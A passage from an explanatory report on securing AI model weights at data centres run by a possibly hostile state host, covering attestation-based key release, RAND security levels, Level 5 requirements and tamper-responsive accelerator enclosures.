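It is more useful to release keys remotely, and only after attestation, as Nvidia describes for one such system. If the keys are kept only in working memory, a server seized while switched off contains an encrypted file but no key to it. The developer can also stop sending keys if something looks wrong, which protects future models much as a new card protected future broadcasts. But Chuang and colleagues showed with TEE.fail that an attacker can use a stolen attestation key to make an unprotected server pass the check. And once the developer has sent the key to a genuine server, the operator can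 choose when to attack that server.

The operator of a site also controls the power, the cooling and every cable. It can record encrypted traffic, restart machines and work for months without anyone else seeing. It can also keep a copy of the encrypted weights and wait for a better attack on the key, although waiting helps only if the model keeps its value. If one attack succeeds, the operator has the decrypted weights and the developer cannot revoke its access to them.

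The developer's advantages depend on the state's cooperation, while most of the state's come from holding the hardware. The arrangement is therefore reasonable if the state is friendly and has something to lose if inspectors find tampering. If the state is hostile, the developer's most reliable control is its choice of which weights to send.

### RAND's highest level and who controls the building

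In 2024 Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, defined five security levels for protecting model weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a co-author's company, counts 38 kinds of attack in the report, which also estimates which attackers could carry out each one. *Security*, a 2025 talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes Level 1 as stopping amateurs, Level 3 as meant to stop cybercrime groups and insiders, and Level 5 as meant for a developer that a state treats as a priority target.

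Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* sets out RAND's list of physical threats, which includes breaking through hardware security, an armed break-in and a military takeover. A takeover would give a state control of a building designed to keep it out.

The March 2026 draft by Thiergart and colleagues describes what Level 5 would require. Servers that handle the weights would have no connection to outside networks, and nobody could enter their rooms alone. A physical limit on outgoing data would slow any theft that got past the other defences. At an illustrative limit of one megabit per second, a terabyte of weights would take

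8 × 10¹² bits / 10⁶ bits per second = 8 million seconds

or about 93 days. These measures work because the developer employs the guards and controls the cables. A state that runs the building can send its own people in and connect whatever it likes, so a Level 5 rating for the site would say little about theft by the site's operator.

The requirements for the accelerators are more relevant. Thiergart and colleagues want tamper protection around the processor cores and the memory that holds unencrypted weights, and they want accelerators that can deny the server's main processor access. They point out that makers of current commercial accelerators exclude physical attacks from their security promises. Memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, still depends on the server processor's trusted execution environment, which TEE.fail attacked. The group behind the draft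 is aiming for 2028 or 2029 because new hardware features take years to develop.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) is more optimistic. It claims that a Level 5 site for running trained models can be built today with proven technologies. The design divides the system into separate parts, uses data diodes, which let information travel in only one direction, and uses mathematical methods to check that critical components do only what they should. The two timetables conflict less than they appear to, because RAND's site only runs trained models, with fixed software and limited connections, while the draft standard also covers training and research. But RAND recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next step, so its claim is based on confidence in the components, not on a test of a finished site. The claim also depends on restricted physical access, which a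 hostile host would not respect.

### Enclosures that erase their keys

Several groups have proposed tamper response for AI accelerators, which would protect the chips even in a building the developer doesn't control. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a sealed enclosure containing the accelerator, its memory and a second processor that checks how the accelerator is used. If sensors detected interference, a separate circuit would wipe the secrets on both chips. It could also permanently disable the accelerator by blowing many tiny fuses. The circuit would have no outside connection, so nobody could trigger it remotely.

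A companion report, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), considers enclosures ranging in size from one chip to a rack or more. It notes that makers of cryptographic processors have used them for decades, and that a certification scheme, FIPS 140, already measures their physical defences. It warns that some older methods of showing tampering may not be secure, since people can apparently defeat Cold War seals.

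Ordinary tamper response needs a battery to work while the device is off. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests avoiding this with a physical unclonable function, which turns tiny manufacturing differences into a key:

1. At start-up, the device measures physical properties of its own enclosure.
2. It calculates a key from the measurements and uses it to decrypt the stored secrets.
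3. If someone has drilled or cut the enclosure, the measurements change, the device calculates the wrong key, and the secrets stay encrypted.

This would protect a device that is switched off. While it is running, the key already exists, so the device would have to keep measuring the enclosure and react to any change.

Accelerators are difficult to seal. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists two obstacles, the need for strong cooling and for fast connections between chips. Both the cooling and the connections have to pass through the enclosure, and the paper describes combining them with tamper response at a reasonable cost as an unsolved problem. A false alarm that destroyed a rack of 72 accelerators would also cost almost $2.9 million, at $40,000 each. An owner might therefore want less sensitive alarms, which would let an attacker do more without triggering them.

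Nobody appears to have published an adversarial test of such an enclosure around a working data-centre accelerator. The nearest precedent is the IBM 4758, where attackers extracted its keys using permitted commands rather than a physical attack. An accelerator's enclosure would have the same limitation. It must let questions in and answers out, so a flaw in the software that handles them could expose the weights even if the enclosure stayed intact.
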